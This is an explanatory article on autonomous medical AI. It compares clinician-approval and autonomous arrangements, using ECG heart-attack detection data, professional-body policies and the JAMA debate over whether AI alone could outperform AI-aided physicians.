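# Autonomous medical decision systems: speed, accuracy and human oversight in patient care

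## What autonomous medical decision systems are and how they are judged

An autonomous medical decision system is software, or a device that runs software, whose diagnostic or treatment decisions take effect without a clinician first approving each one. Most medical AI instead provides decision support, in which the software offers a reading, a score or a recommendation and a clinician decides what to do. The same algorithm can serve either purpose, depending on whether a clinician must approve its output before it affects the patient's care.

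### One patient, three arrangements

Suppose a patient walks into an emergency department with chest pain. The patient may have a clot in one of the coronary arteries, which supply the heart muscle with blood. Muscle without blood starts to die, and under guidelines, doctors have at most 90 minutes from the patient's arrival to reach the artery with a catheter, take images of it (angiography) and open it with a balloon. A nurse records an electrocardiogram (ECG), a ten-second trace of the heart's electrical activity, and an AI model gives the trace a high score for signs of a blocked artery.

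If the hospital uses the model for advice, the score appears on a doctor's screen, and nothing else happens until the doctor calls the catheter team. Engineers call this *human in the loop*, meaning a clinician must approve each decision before it takes effect.

The hospital could instead let the software page the catheter team and give the doctor a few minutes to cancel. In this arrangement, called *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a clinician watches and can stop or reverse it. If a busy doctor does nothing, the treatment now goes ahead, whereas under the advisory arrangement it would not.

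With the human *out of the loop*, the software pages the team without anyone checking the case first. A cardiologist still performs the procedure and will see on the images whether the artery is blocked, so the hospital has handed over only the decision to start.

The American Medical Association (AMA) makes similar distinctions in the code set that US doctors use to report their services. The AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, which its editorial panel revised in May 2026, divides "autonomous" software into three levels. Level I software recommends a diagnosis or treatment that a physician must implement or reject. It is effectively decision support, since a clinician still decides every case. Level II software acts unless a physician uses a "reasonable opportunity" to negate the action. Level III software starts treatment automatically, and a physician oversees its performance, typically over many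 interventions. The panel has accepted 43 codes for AI services since 2021, including codes for software that only assists a physician, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* (2026).

### Levels of autonomy

Newer systems complicate the picture. A medical "agent", usually built on a large language model, plans a task in steps and calls on other software to carry them out. For these, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, propose three levels, which they adapt from scales for self-driving cars and surgical robots:

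- **Level 1, assisted.** The agent answers queries, suggests findings or fills in a draft report. A clinician confirms every decision.
- **Level 2, cooperative.** The agent breaks the task down by itself, picks its tools and presents a combined result. A clinician reviews that result before any clinical action and can override it.
- **Level 3, fully autonomous.** The agent runs the whole workflow, from checking the quality of a scan through diagnosis to writing the report and booking the follow-up. It hands a case to a clinician only when an exception arises, a step known as escalation.

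Zhu and colleagues think that no current system fully achieves Level 3, though they count some automated radiology pipelines as steps towards it. Their Level 3 requires autonomy across an entire workflow, so a medical system can be autonomous without reaching it. For example, a defibrillator that decides by itself whether to deliver a shock is autonomous in that one decision but far from Level 3.

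For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and researchers in the United States who work with medical agents. Nearly all of them described deployed systems as dependent on human oversight, and one called current systems "0% autonomous". They disagreed about what "agentic" means, so one could count a product as an agent while another did not. The interviews ran from August to December 2025, before Utah's pilots of AI prescribing, so the 0% figure is already slightly out of date.

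No single scale is generally accepted. *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (2026) uses levels from 0 to 5, with a clinician confirming the AI's work at Level 2 and no human involvement only at Level 5. A "Level 2" system therefore waits for approval on two of these scales, but on the AMA's it goes ahead unless someone objects. It is safer for a hospital to ask what the system does if the clinician does nothing than to rely on the level number.

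### Counting errors in 1,000 patients

How well such systems work is separate from how much they do alone, and there is little evidence of how well agents work. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in medicine*, mapped 557 studies and found that evaluations relied mostly on public benchmarks, simulations, past records and small panels of experts. Researchers checked safety and the effect on clinical work less consistently. Older, narrower systems such as ECG readers have a longer record. Chest pain is a good worked example because two Swedish studies cover nearly everyone who came in with it.

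*Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction* (Lindow, Nyström and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial model called Queen of Hearts on stored ECGs from 24,511 chest-pain patients at five emergency departments. Doctors had already established, from angiography and other records, that 467 of the patients (1.9%) had a blocked artery. Three of the authors have a financial stake in the model's maker, although the company staff who ran the software did not know the diagnoses. *Predicting Occlusion Myocardial Infarctions in the Emergency Department Using Artificial Intelligence* (Nyström, Björkelund and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the researchers built at Lund University using the same group of patients. They kept a quarter of the patients out of training and tested the model on them.

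The table scales both sets of results to 1,000 patients, of whom 19 have a blocked artery and 981 do not. The standard rule is based on one change in the ECG trace, a raised ST segment. Queen of Hearts gives each ECG a score from 0 to 1, and the hospital chooses the score above which the alarm sounds.

| Test | Result available | Blocked arteries found | Blocked arteries missed | False alarms | Correctly not flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
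|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ECG rule | Minutes | 4 | 15 | 21 | 960 | 23% | 98% | 17% |
| Queen of Hearts, alarm above 0.50 | Minutes | 10 | 9 | 10 | 971 | 52% | 99% | 51% |
| Queen of Hearts, alarm above 0.05 | Minutes | 12 | 7 | 33 | 948 | 64% | 97% | 27% |
| Lund model, history and ECG | Minutes | 8 | 11 | 21 | 960 | 44% | 98% | 28% |
| Lund model, with a blood test added | Within 45 minutes | 12 | 7 | 25 | 956 | 64% | 97% | 33% |

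*Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the condition whom the system correctly flags. For Queen of Hearts at its usual setting of 0.50, that is 10 of 19. *Specificity* is the share of patients without the condition whom the system correctly leaves unflagged, here 971 of 981. A doctor responding to an alarm also needs to know how likely it is to be right, which neither figure measures. This is the *positive predictive value*, here 10 of 20, so half the system's alarms are wrong even though its specificity is 99%.

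The cause is the rarity of the condition. One per cent of 981 people is about 10, and half of 19 people is also about 10, so the true and false alarms come out equal. In general, where prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If 200 of the 1,000 patients had a blocked artery and the model's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, it would find 104 of them and raise 8 false alarms, so 93% of its alarms would be right. In practice, sensitivity and specificity also change with the mix of patients. Swedish ambulance crews take the obvious cases straight to the catheter laboratory, which leaves the emergency department with traces that are harder to read. Lindow and colleagues suggest this as a reason the model's sensitivity was lower than in an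 earlier study.

The *negative predictive value*, the share of unflagged patients who do not have the condition, makes a device look better than it is when the condition is rare. Queen of Hearts scores 99%, but a device that never sounded an alarm would score 98% in the same patients, because 981 in 1,000 of them have no blocked artery.

The model raised false alarms for 237 patients in the full data, but 133 of them were having another kind of heart attack, in which no artery is blocked and a catheter team is not needed at once.

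### Moving the threshold, or waiting

Lowering the alarm threshold from 0.50 to 0.05 finds two more blocked arteries per 1,000 patients and raises 23 more false alarms. In the full data, there are about ten extra false alarms for each extra blocked artery found. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. Ten false alarms matter little if each only prompts a doctor to look at the trace again, but they matter much more if each leads to calling in the catheter team and sending a patient for an invasive procedure. A threshold that suits decision support may therefore be quite wrong for the same software acting alone. Nyström and colleagues judged that even a predictive value of 35%, from the fullest version of their model, might be too low to trigger emergency angiography, and they want physicians to make that decision.

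A hospital can also set two thresholds and let the software decide only the clear cases. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence–based ECG algorithm for the early diagnosis*, Champetier, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a Korean model this way in Europe, with any heart attack as the target. In one group of about 5,000 patients, treating only the lowest scores as safe gave a sensitivity of 97.6% and a specificity of 16.8%. Flagging only the highest scores gave a sensitivity of 50.9% and a specificity of 88.3%. About two-thirds of the patients fell between the thresholds and needed further tests. The model would have ruled out 23 patients who had heart attacks, and about half of those it flagged had no heart attack.

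The other way to gain accuracy is to wait for more information. Damaged heart muscle releases a protein called troponin, which a blood test can measure. In the Lund study, the ECG was available within a few minutes of arrival and the troponin result within 45. Adding troponin raised the number of blocked arteries found from 8 to 12 per 1,000 patients, but waiting for it took up to half of the 90 minutes that the guidelines allow. Queen of Hearts at its low threshold also finds 12, without the wait, but it raises 33 false alarms, compared with 25 for the Lund model with troponin. These are different models and the Lund figures rest on fewer patients, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that part of the benefit of waiting is fewer false alarms, and that a hospital could act sooner if it accepted more of them. Bedside troponin tests, which Nyström and colleagues point to, give a result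 within minutes and may shorten the wait.

### Three kinds of delay

Time to treatment is the interval from a patient's first contact with care to the start of treatment. It includes the time needed to gather data and reach a decision, any time a clinician spends reviewing that decision, and the time staff take to carry it out. AI shortens only the first of these unless the hospital also removes the review or lets it happen during treatment, as in the human-on-the-loop arrangement.

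*An Artificial Intelligence-Based Alarm Strategy Facilitates Management of Acute Myocardial Infarction* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes an AI model connected to the emergency department of a hospital in Taipei. The model scored each ECG within 10 seconds and, if the score was high, sent a phone message to the emergency doctor and the cardiologist on duty, who still made the decision. The median time from the ECG to the call for the catheter team fell from 6 minutes to 4, and the median time from arrival to opening the artery fell from 69 minutes to 61.

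The machine reads the ECG in seconds, so people must have spent most of the remaining 4 minutes receiving the message, checking the trace and making the call. Removing review would have saved only those few minutes out of about an hour. The rest went on recording the ECG, moving the patient and doing the procedure. The hospital's targets divide the time similarly, with 10 minutes to record the ECG, 10 to call the team, 35 to get the patient to the laboratory and 35 to open the artery. The AI is also unlikely to account for the whole 8-minute gain, because the step it sped up became only 2 minutes shorter. The study compared 57 patients before the change with 32 after it, and other things may have changed in between.

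According to the review *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease*, AI reading of ECGs in a randomized trial called ARISE cut the median time from arrival to treatment from 96 minutes to 82, so most of the delay remained.

The Swedish patients waited far longer. Among those with a blocked artery who had angiography, the median wait was nearly six and a half hours, and only 25 of the 467 had it within 90 minutes. More than three-quarters of the 467 did not meet the standard ECG rule, so the delay was probably because nobody had yet concluded that an artery was blocked. For such a patient, an AI alarm could save hours even if a doctor took five minutes to confirm it. Removing the doctor's review matters most where no doctor is free to do it, and Liu and colleagues note that regional and rural hospitals often have no cardiologist on site.

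There are three main positions on how much these systems should decide alone. The first is that a clinician should make the final decision in every case. The second is that AI should decide alone where it does the job better than clinicians. The third is that AI should be given autonomy one task at a time, as the evidence for each task comes in. Supporters of these positions disagree partly about facts: whether faster decisions keep more patients alive, how accurate AI is on real patients, whether clinicians who review its output correct more errors than they add, and how much time their review takes. The rest of the disagreement is about who has the authority to let a machine treat patients and who is responsible when a patient is harmed.

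## The case for leaving the final decision to a clinician

The main medical organizations hold that software may advise on a patient's care but a clinician should decide. In line with this view, the American Medical Association (AMA) uses "AI" to stand for "augmented intelligence", which its *Artificial intelligence vs. augmented intelligence* defines as technology designed to enhance human intelligence rather than replace it. In June 2026, the AMA's House of Delegates, which sets its policy, adopted the principle that AI should be an assistive tool and not "an autonomous decision-maker".

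Two months later, the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society, a nonprofit that promotes digital health tools, published a framework with five "enduring responsibilities" for doctors: keeping patients' trust through human contact, exercising clinical judgment, leading changes in practice, overseeing the use of technology and training their successors. Clinical judgment is the responsibility most relevant to autonomous systems. The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) states that software can supply information and find patterns, but physicians remain responsible for weighing the risks and fitting the decision to the patient's circumstances and goals.

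Under the same framework, physicians help define "where human oversight remains essential", which implies that it is not essential everywhere, so the framework does not quite demand that a doctor approve every decision. In October, the AMA went further and published guidance on AI agents that do clinical work. Its central principle, according to Kallur in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, is that clinical authority "should be earned through evidence" and can change as performance does. A month later, the AMA adopted a policy that AI cannot hold a physician's license. The association now seems to be defending doctors' control over the terms on which AI gains authority more than their right to approve each case.

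The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, also says that AI must remain in a "supportive role", according to Advisory Board's *AI and physicians*. The World Health Organization's guidance on AI lists autonomy, safety, transparency, fairness and accountability as core principles. In *Artificial intelligence in trauma care*, Bignami, Berdini and Bellini (2026) interpret these principles to mean that AI must support clinical judgment rather than replace it.

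Four arguments lie behind these positions, and they do not all support the same role for the clinician.

### What the record leaves out

Jolene Ackerson, a consultant and former physician assistant in a neurological intensive care unit, recalls several patients who looked stable according to their scans and their scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates consciousness by eye opening, speech and movement. Something still seemed wrong to her, and she acted on it. She writes for Advisory Board that each patient's outcome would have been different if she had relied on the data alone.

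This is hard to weigh because Ackerson does not describe what she noticed or how often the same feeling proved wrong, and people tend to remember the hunches that were right. A clinician's instinct, like an ECG alarm, has a positive predictive value, and nobody has measured hers. Some of what the record omits is also missing only because nobody asked the patient, and software can collect it. *Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary that favors AI "teammates" over AI doctors, acknowledges that Google's conversational system AMIE beat primary care doctors on 30 of 32 measures of a diagnostic conversation. AMIE did so by text, with unlimited time and no real patients.

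A rule that a clinician must approve each of the software's decisions would have given Ackerson nothing to approve or reject, because software that classified a patient as stable would have proposed nothing. Her patients benefited because she was at the bedside and free to act. A hospital can keep clinicians at the bedside and free to act while letting software make some decisions alone.

An approval rule would be more useful against the kind of mistake that Avani Patel, a Mississippi physician, described at the AMA's June meeting. She had heard the story from another delegate. In her account, which appears in *AMA adopts policy pushing back on AI* (2026), an AI program reported that a patient had an HbA1c of 11.2 and diagnosed diabetes. HbA1c reflects average blood sugar over the past few months, and diabetes begins at 6.5%, so 11.2 would mean the disease was badly out of control. The number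 was really the patient's hemoglobin level, for which 11.2 is at worst slightly low. A doctor who looked at the laboratory report would probably have noticed, but the correct label was presumably in the record, so a simple automatic check might have caught the mistake too.

### Facts and values

Suppose an 88-year-old woman with advanced cancer comes to the emergency department with chest pain, and the AI model correctly detects a blocked artery from her ECG. That finding justifies paging the catheter team, but doing so would be wrong for her because she told her family doctor last year that she wanted no more invasive procedures. A more accurate model would not help, because this one has made no factual mistake. A doctor could ask her what she wants, and might learn that she has changed her mind now that she is in pain.

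Choosing a system's settings also involves value judgments. The alarm threshold of an ECG model reflects how many false alarms a hospital will accept to find one more blocked artery. The hospital sets that threshold in advance for every patient, but a clinician can depart from it for a patient who dreads the follow-up procedure or one who would accept almost any risk to avoid a missed heart attack.

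However, the values in question belong to the patient, not the doctor. If those values are what matters, the approval should come from the patient, and software can request it or check for a recorded refusal. Bignami and colleagues describe a proposal by the ethicists Rose and Shapiro for deciding when hospitals should seek consent. Hospitals would obtain full informed consent before using an autonomous system but would only notify patients about tools that a clinician supervises. The choice between consent and notification would depend on the system's autonomy, how far it departs from standard practice, how much it interacts with the patient, the clinical risk and the administrative burden. A patient could then knowingly choose to have a machine decide.

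When a patient is unconscious and cannot consent, the doctor often does not know the patient's wishes either and has to rely on the legal exceptions for emergency care. The argument from values is therefore strong when there is a real choice and time to discuss it, such as whether a frail patient should start dialysis. It is weak for a cardiac arrest, because almost anyone who has not refused resuscitation in advance would want a defibrillator shock.

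### Someone to explain and reconsider

Suppose an insurer uses software to deny coverage for more rehabilitation after a man's stroke. His daughter suspects that the software relied on an old assessment, from before he could stand. She needs someone who can explain the denial, look at the new assessment and change the decision. The AMA's June policy opposes substituting autonomous or semiautonomous AI for a physician's review of insurance coverage, and the AMA wants insurers to disclose the clinical logic, data and guidelines behind each denial.

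An AI system that gives a different answer when it is run again has not necessarily reconsidered the case. A professor of medicine told Aránguiz Dias and colleagues about asking a group of AI agents which clinical trials a patient could join. For the same patient and the same question, the agents sometimes listed four trials and sometimes none. A patient could ask a doctor to explain such a change.

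Still, all the daughter needs is a way to appeal to a person after the refusal, so a person need not approve it first. She may even be better off with a good appeal than with a doctor who signs hundreds of refusals a day and barely reads them.

An appeal comes too late if the decision cannot be undone. The same professor thought a moderate error rate might be tolerable in primary care, where a follow-up visit allows correction, but not in the emergency room, where decisions are often irreversible. But waiting for a reviewer can also do the most harm in an emergency.

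### Someone to discipline

Deep brain stimulation treats movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease by sending electrical pulses through electrodes in the brain. A professor of biomedical engineering told Aránguiz Dias and colleagues about an AI assistant that helps program the device and cuts the clinician's time per patient from 15 minutes to 5. The clinician still reviews the settings before they take effect. If she repeatedly approved harmful ones, her hospital could suspend her and the state medical board could take away her license. These penalties, which software doesn't face, give her good reason to use the five minutes to check the settings carefully.

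The clinician's license matters more because medical AI gets so little other oversight. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, says in Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026) that federal regulators never review the vast majority of medical AI, and that state regulators probably don't either. For many products, then, the doctor may be the only party a public body already has direct power over. Utah's licensing board shared the AMA's concern about who oversees treatment and objected to the state's pilot of AI prescribing.

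But discipline is meant to make care safer, and there are other ways to do that. A company can correct or withdraw a faulty program in every hospital at once, while removing one bad doctor does little to improve the others. Courts and regulators can also penalize the company. If a clinician has no fair chance of catching an error, the threat of punishment doesn't help, and she takes the blame for a decision she could not really check.

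Doctors are worried about this. Under US malpractice law, as Aránguiz Dias and colleagues describe it, they can face blame both for following harmful AI advice and for ignoring good advice. In November 2026, the AMA resolved to seek laws that protect doctors who decline to use an AI tool or to follow its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The AMA also wants vendors, not doctors, to be liable when a defective product harms a patient. The request is understandable, but it is in tension with the argument from discipline, because final authority means the power to overrule the software, and a broad enough law would make doctors less answerable for using that power.

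### What clinicians want

In Sermo's *AI Is Moving Faster Than Healthcare Can Keep Up*, 99% of 116 US clinicians agreed that physicians should have final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. Sermo, an online network for doctors that also runs surveys, collected the answers from a small convenience sample on its own platform within five hours on July 30, 2026. The respondents included nurse practitioners and physician assistants, although Sermo calls them "physicians" throughout. The sample had no separate groups for emergency doctors or radiologists, whose work is among the most likely to be affected.

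A general statement about authority is also easy to agree with, and the respondents were divided when Sermo asked a more specific question. Only 42% thought a physician should always review AI recommendations before patients see them. Another 49% would allow unreviewed recommendations in low-risk or very specific circumstances, and 9% would allow them in most situations. Yet none wanted AI to manage routine clinical decisions without oversight, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, so they appear more comfortable with AI giving unreviewed advice than with it acting on its own.

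The 45- to 60-minute interviews by Aránguiz Dias and colleagues give more of the reasoning. Most interviewees worked at academic medical centers, technology companies or research institutions. The group included a startup's chief executive, a nurse practitioner and a medical student, but nobody took part as a patient.

The chief executive said that society has no framework for letting something "that's sometimes wrong" operate in a high-stakes setting without a human in the loop. A doctoral student doubted that anyone would ever want to automate the whole path from diagnosis to prescription. A research director in federal health IT preferred "AI in the loop", where software monitors and summarizes while people make every decision.

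Aránguiz Dias and colleagues conclude that liability and accountability limit autonomy as much as technology does. Their interviews are therefore better evidence of what US institutions will permit than of what is safest. Their conclusion that no fully autonomous AI exists in clinical care is too strong, because a product called ChestLink is certified in Europe to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. *Beyond autonomy* generally opposes AI doctors but considers such low-risk, high-volume work suitable for autonomy.

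Doctors also have a professional interest in the answer, since their income and standing depend partly on which decisions remain theirs, and the AMA exists to represent them. The Digital Medicine Society's (2026) agenda for the May 2026 meeting that helped shape the AMA's framework listed the aim of articulating physicians' "non-delegable responsibilities", so the organizers had evidently assumed before the meeting that there were some.

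Having an interest in the outcome does not make an argument wrong, and supporters of autonomous AI have interests too. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and the chief executive of the health company Curai helped write a leading article in its favor. But near-unanimity among doctors is weak evidence about what is best for patients. Researchers can test whether doctors' review corrects more errors than it adds.

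### Patients who cannot reach a clinician

In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, asked whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them in the emergency room. Most people would presumably choose a doctor if one were available, but many patients do not have that choice. The AMA's *A Shared Roadmap for Defining the Physician's Role* accepts that there are too few clinicians and that too many patients get appropriate care late or have limited access to it. It adds that patients are already turning to AI, largely outside the health system.

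All four arguments compare the machine with a clinician who is present and has time to think, but a patient may not have access to one. This is probably the most serious objection to requiring a clinician's approval, because it applies to all four. For example, a man's blood pressure pills might run out three weeks before the next available appointment. If the law forbids software to renew the prescription alone, he goes three weeks without pills and without the benefit of a doctor's perception, a discussion of his values or a person to hold responsible.

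Defenders of clinician control can answer that a doctor could renew the prescription by phone, and that a shortage of doctors is a reason to train more of them. They can also cite Cohen, who notes in the Harvard Gazette that the performance of medical AI depends heavily on how each hospital implements it, and that hospitals mostly do the checking themselves. Checking can be expensive, and some hospitals cannot afford it. A small rural hospital may therefore be the least likely to notice when an autonomous system goes wrong, even though it may have the most to gain from one.

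## The case for letting AI decide alone

The simplest argument for letting AI decide alone is that the alternative is often a late decision or none. If a man would otherwise go three weeks without his blood pressure pills, software that renews his prescription only has to be better than no pills. Khosla Ventures, an investment firm that backs medical AI, says the cost of medical expertise makes it "hierarchically rationed and hard to access".

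Waiting for a clinician can slow care even for patients who have one. Doctors usually adjust insulin in small steps, and each step may have to wait for the next appointment. In a 2023 randomized trial, patients who adjusted their doses with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026).

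Suppose a doctor would make the right decision for 95 patients in 100 and the software for 90. If the doctor is free today, the patients should see her. If she isn't free for three weeks, they are better off with the software, as long as the delay would do more harm across all 100 patients than the software's five extra errors. It would if the patients had chest pain, but probably not if they had sore knees, especially since the wrong drug can be worse than none.

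Rajiva Gupta, an internist, writes in the Hindustan Times article *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* that AI could extend primary care in parts of India with few specialists. He also warns against AI-only care for people who cannot afford a doctor. A shortage of doctors is no reason to remove one who is already available, and it could become an excuse for giving poor patients worse care.

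### The argument in JAMA

A bolder argument is that AI should decide alone even when a doctor is free, because the doctor would make the care worse. Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla made it in August 2026 in the medical journal JAMA, in an opinion article called *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* Emanuel is a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania and a former White House health adviser. The article opens by disagreeing with Robert Wachter, a professor of medicine in San Francisco, whose book *A Giant Leap* predicts that the best care will come from doctors who use AI and that AI alone will be medicine's "economy class". The argument runs as follows:

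1. Generative AI already matches or beats licensed physicians at five cognitive tasks: getting the relevant information from a patient, listing the possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment in line with guidelines, and managing chronic diseases.
2. The gap will widen, because AI is improving quickly while doctors who rely on it lose their own skills (deskilling).
3. Where AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, adding a human to correct its errors lowers performance, whether the human is in the loop or on it.
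4. AI alone will therefore give the best care for these five tasks.

Axios reports a forecast that superior autonomous AI will probably be ready for use in "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030". The forecast is about what AI will be able to do, and hospitals may still not use it by then. Emanuel says in *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026) that widespread use must wait until someone settles how to regulate such systems, who is liable for their mistakes and how to pay for them.

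The forecast also leaves out much of medicine, because robots cannot yet perform surgery, deliver babies or carry out colonoscopies by themselves. The authors make another exception for radiology, where they think AI and doctors work best together because AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). This fits their third premise, which applies only where AI is already ahead. The radiology exception is awkward, though, because ChestLink, one of the few products that already works without a doctor, reads X-rays.

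### How a reviewer can add errors

The third premise rests on the fact that a doctor who can overrule the AI can also overrule it when it is right. A second check meant to catch mistakes can therefore add them. Emanuel's example in Southwick is an AI that is right 99.9% of the time.

In 10,000 decisions, this AI makes 10 errors. Suppose the doctor corrects half of them but wrongly changes 1 in 500 of the correct decisions. She removes 5 errors and adds about 20, so patients end up with 25 errors instead of 10. To do no net harm, she could spoil at most 1 correct decision in 2,000. If the AI were right only 90% of the time, the same doctor would remove 500 errors, and she could spoil 1 correct decision in 18 before her review did more harm than good. In general, review reduces errors only if:

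AI's error rate × share of errors corrected > (1 − AI's error rate) × share of correct decisions spoiled

So the case against review gets stronger as AI improves, but 99.9% is far above the accuracy found in the research cited to support that case. In one such study, of 461 real patient visits, the AI's treatment recommendations were optimal 77.1% of the time, according to Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026). At that level, a doctor who improved half of the poor recommendations could spoil one in seven of the good ones and still break even. The calculation also treats all errors as equal, but a doctor who adds 20 harmless errors and prevents 5 deaths has done something useful.

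Pooled experiments in medicine and other fields fit the premise, and people with nothing to gain from Curai or OpenAI could reach it from the same evidence. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), published in a BMJ journal, also accepts that AI alone can beat humans using the same AI at complex medical reasoning. It adds that many of the people in these studies had never used an advanced generative system. Reviewers with training might do better. The premise also concerns doctors who check the AI's decisions, so it gives little reason to object to an AI that escalates the cases it is least sure about.

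### The chess analogy

One argument for letting AI decide alone is that medicine may follow chess. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. An unaided human last beat an unaided computer in 2005. By 2017, computers playing alone had overtaken even the best teams of humans and computers, according to Medical Economics.

These dates partly undercut the third premise. If computers were consistently better than people from 2005 but overtook the mixed teams only later, some time before 2017, a human partner may have stayed useful for years after falling behind. Chess suggests that human help eventually becomes a hindrance, but not that this happens as soon as the machine is better. A hospital that removed its doctors as soon as a machine outperformed them might be acting years too early.

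The analogy also fails because a chess program has complete information about the position, while medical software works from a record that may be incomplete or wrong. A comment below a post about the article by the oncologist Vinay Prasad describes a real record that listed a patient as both pregnant and due for prostate cancer screening. Better reasoning from such a record can still lead to the wrong treatment.

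A chess program also gets the result as soon as the game ends, and can play again. A missed cancer may take years to appear, by which time the patient may have moved to another hospital. Emanuel concedes in Southwick that nobody knows exactly how often doctors misdiagnose patients, so it is hard to tell when AI has become more accurate than they are. Insulin dosing is closer to chess, because a blood sugar reading soon shows whether the dose was too high or too low.

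Lastly, patients want different things, whereas chess players all want to win. NDTV's *Dr. ChatGPT Is Getting Remarkably Good At Diagnosing Health Problems* gives the example of two men with the same slow-growing prostate tumor, who may have good reason to choose different treatments.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler have since offered a second comparison, in a reply that Wachter (2026) published as *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*. They say that people driving cars with automatic safety features still kill 70% more people than Waymo's driverless cars would. This is closer to medicine because lives are at stake, but crashes are much easier to count than wrong diagnoses.

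### Real patients

Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, disputes the first premise. Hiltzik (2026) reports in *AI isn’t ready to be your doctor yet* that Topol calls himself an AI optimist. But Topol pointed out on X that the studies in the JAMA article were not based on real-world medicine, so the claim that AI may outperform doctors "remains unproven".

Emanuel and his colleagues largely accept this. Most of their evidence comes from simulated cases, such as the actors who played patients for Google's AMIE and the written cases given to Microsoft's diagnostic system. They also acknowledge that in a few recent studies doctors did as well as AI or better, including at diagnosing an intermittent irregular heartbeat, and that language models still make unpredictable mistakes when researchers deliberately try to cause them. Emanuel says live studies are lacking because hospitals have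 no settled rules on regulation, liability or payment under which to run them.

Simulations may make AI look better than it is because someone has already chosen the relevant facts. Wachter agrees that AI will often beat doctors when it has "a curated set of facts", and that doctors may then hinder it. But he doubts its ability to collect those facts, since patients often don't know which of their symptoms matter. He cites an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople described the case than when it received a written case.

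Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that these laypeople were passing on someone else's symptoms. One of them reported "the worst headache" of a patient's life, a warning sign of bleeding around the brain, as a "bad headache". A real patient would probably have told the AI how bad it was. This criticism is fair, but a real patient may still not think to mention a symptom, and the AI may not ask about it.

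Their best evidence is the study of 461 visits. The AI questioned real patients in an online chat and recommended treatment, then doctors saw the patients and made their own recommendations. The doctors' recommendations were optimal 67.1% of the time, ten percentage points less often than the AI's, even though the doctors had access to the AI's advice. This supports the first and third premises. However, the doctors may not have read the advice, and the study compared recommendations rather than how patients fared afterwards.

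The paper also argues that most studies understate what AI can do, because researchers tested older models, often without adapting them to the task. It dismisses a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, on the grounds that 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. Newer models are probably better, but as epocrates notes, the models behind the favorable results are out of date too. So the first premise still holds as a forecast despite Topol's objection, but it does not yet justify removing doctors from the care of real patients.

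### Better decisions and better outcomes

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, the physician Sumant Ranji disputes that the conclusion follows from the premises. He draws on decades of efforts to improve hospitals, which have often improved the process of care, such as whether a doctor orders the recommended test, without improving the outcome, such as whether the patient recovers.

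All five tasks in the JAMA article are parts of the care process, so an AI could do them better than a doctor without making patients healthier. Ranji's example is a trial in Kenyan clinics, where AI advice improved the recording of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. The clinicians there still made the decisions, so Emanuel could reply that the trial did not test AI deciding alone. But the trial still shows Ranji's point that better decisions on paper may not help patients.

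The argument therefore also depends on the premise that doing these tasks better makes patients better off. Ranji accepts that some processes are strongly linked to outcomes, and the argument can still hold for those. Opening a blocked coronary artery sooner is a plausible example. The conclusion doesn't follow when the link is weak, as when a more complete list of possible diagnoses leads to the same treatment.

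Wachter raises a different objection, that the conclusion commits what he calls the doorman fallacy. TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* recounts that people expected automatic doors to replace doormen, but luxury buildings still employ doormen, who also take in parcels, feed pets and listen to complaints. Doctors likewise do more than diagnose and prescribe. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that keeping a doorman, unlike keeping a doctor involved in decisions, doesn't cause deaths.

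Wachter is probably right that patients will still want a person, but that person need not approve the AI's decisions or even be a doctor. Prasad suggests that AI and a kind local nurse who makes home visits might suit some cancer patients better than a trip to an oncologist's office. The JAMA conclusion, which covers only five tasks, is compatible with that arrangement.

If doctors lose skill by relying on AI, as the second premise holds, they will lose more when AI does the work alone. But Emanuel says hospitals will need skilled doctors when a power cut or cyberattack disables their computers. Hospitals would therefore have to pay for doctors to get the practice that everyday care no longer provides.

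### The authors' interests

Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online clinic that uses AI to treat patients and a medical team to handle prescriptions and complicated cases. His father, Vinod, has invested in Curai and was an early investor in OpenAI. Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with health care holdings, according to The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*. All three could profit if regulators stopped requiring a doctor's approval. The Medical Republic also criticizes a JAMA press release for calling the article a "peer-reviewed study", although the article is an opinion piece and reports no new experiment.

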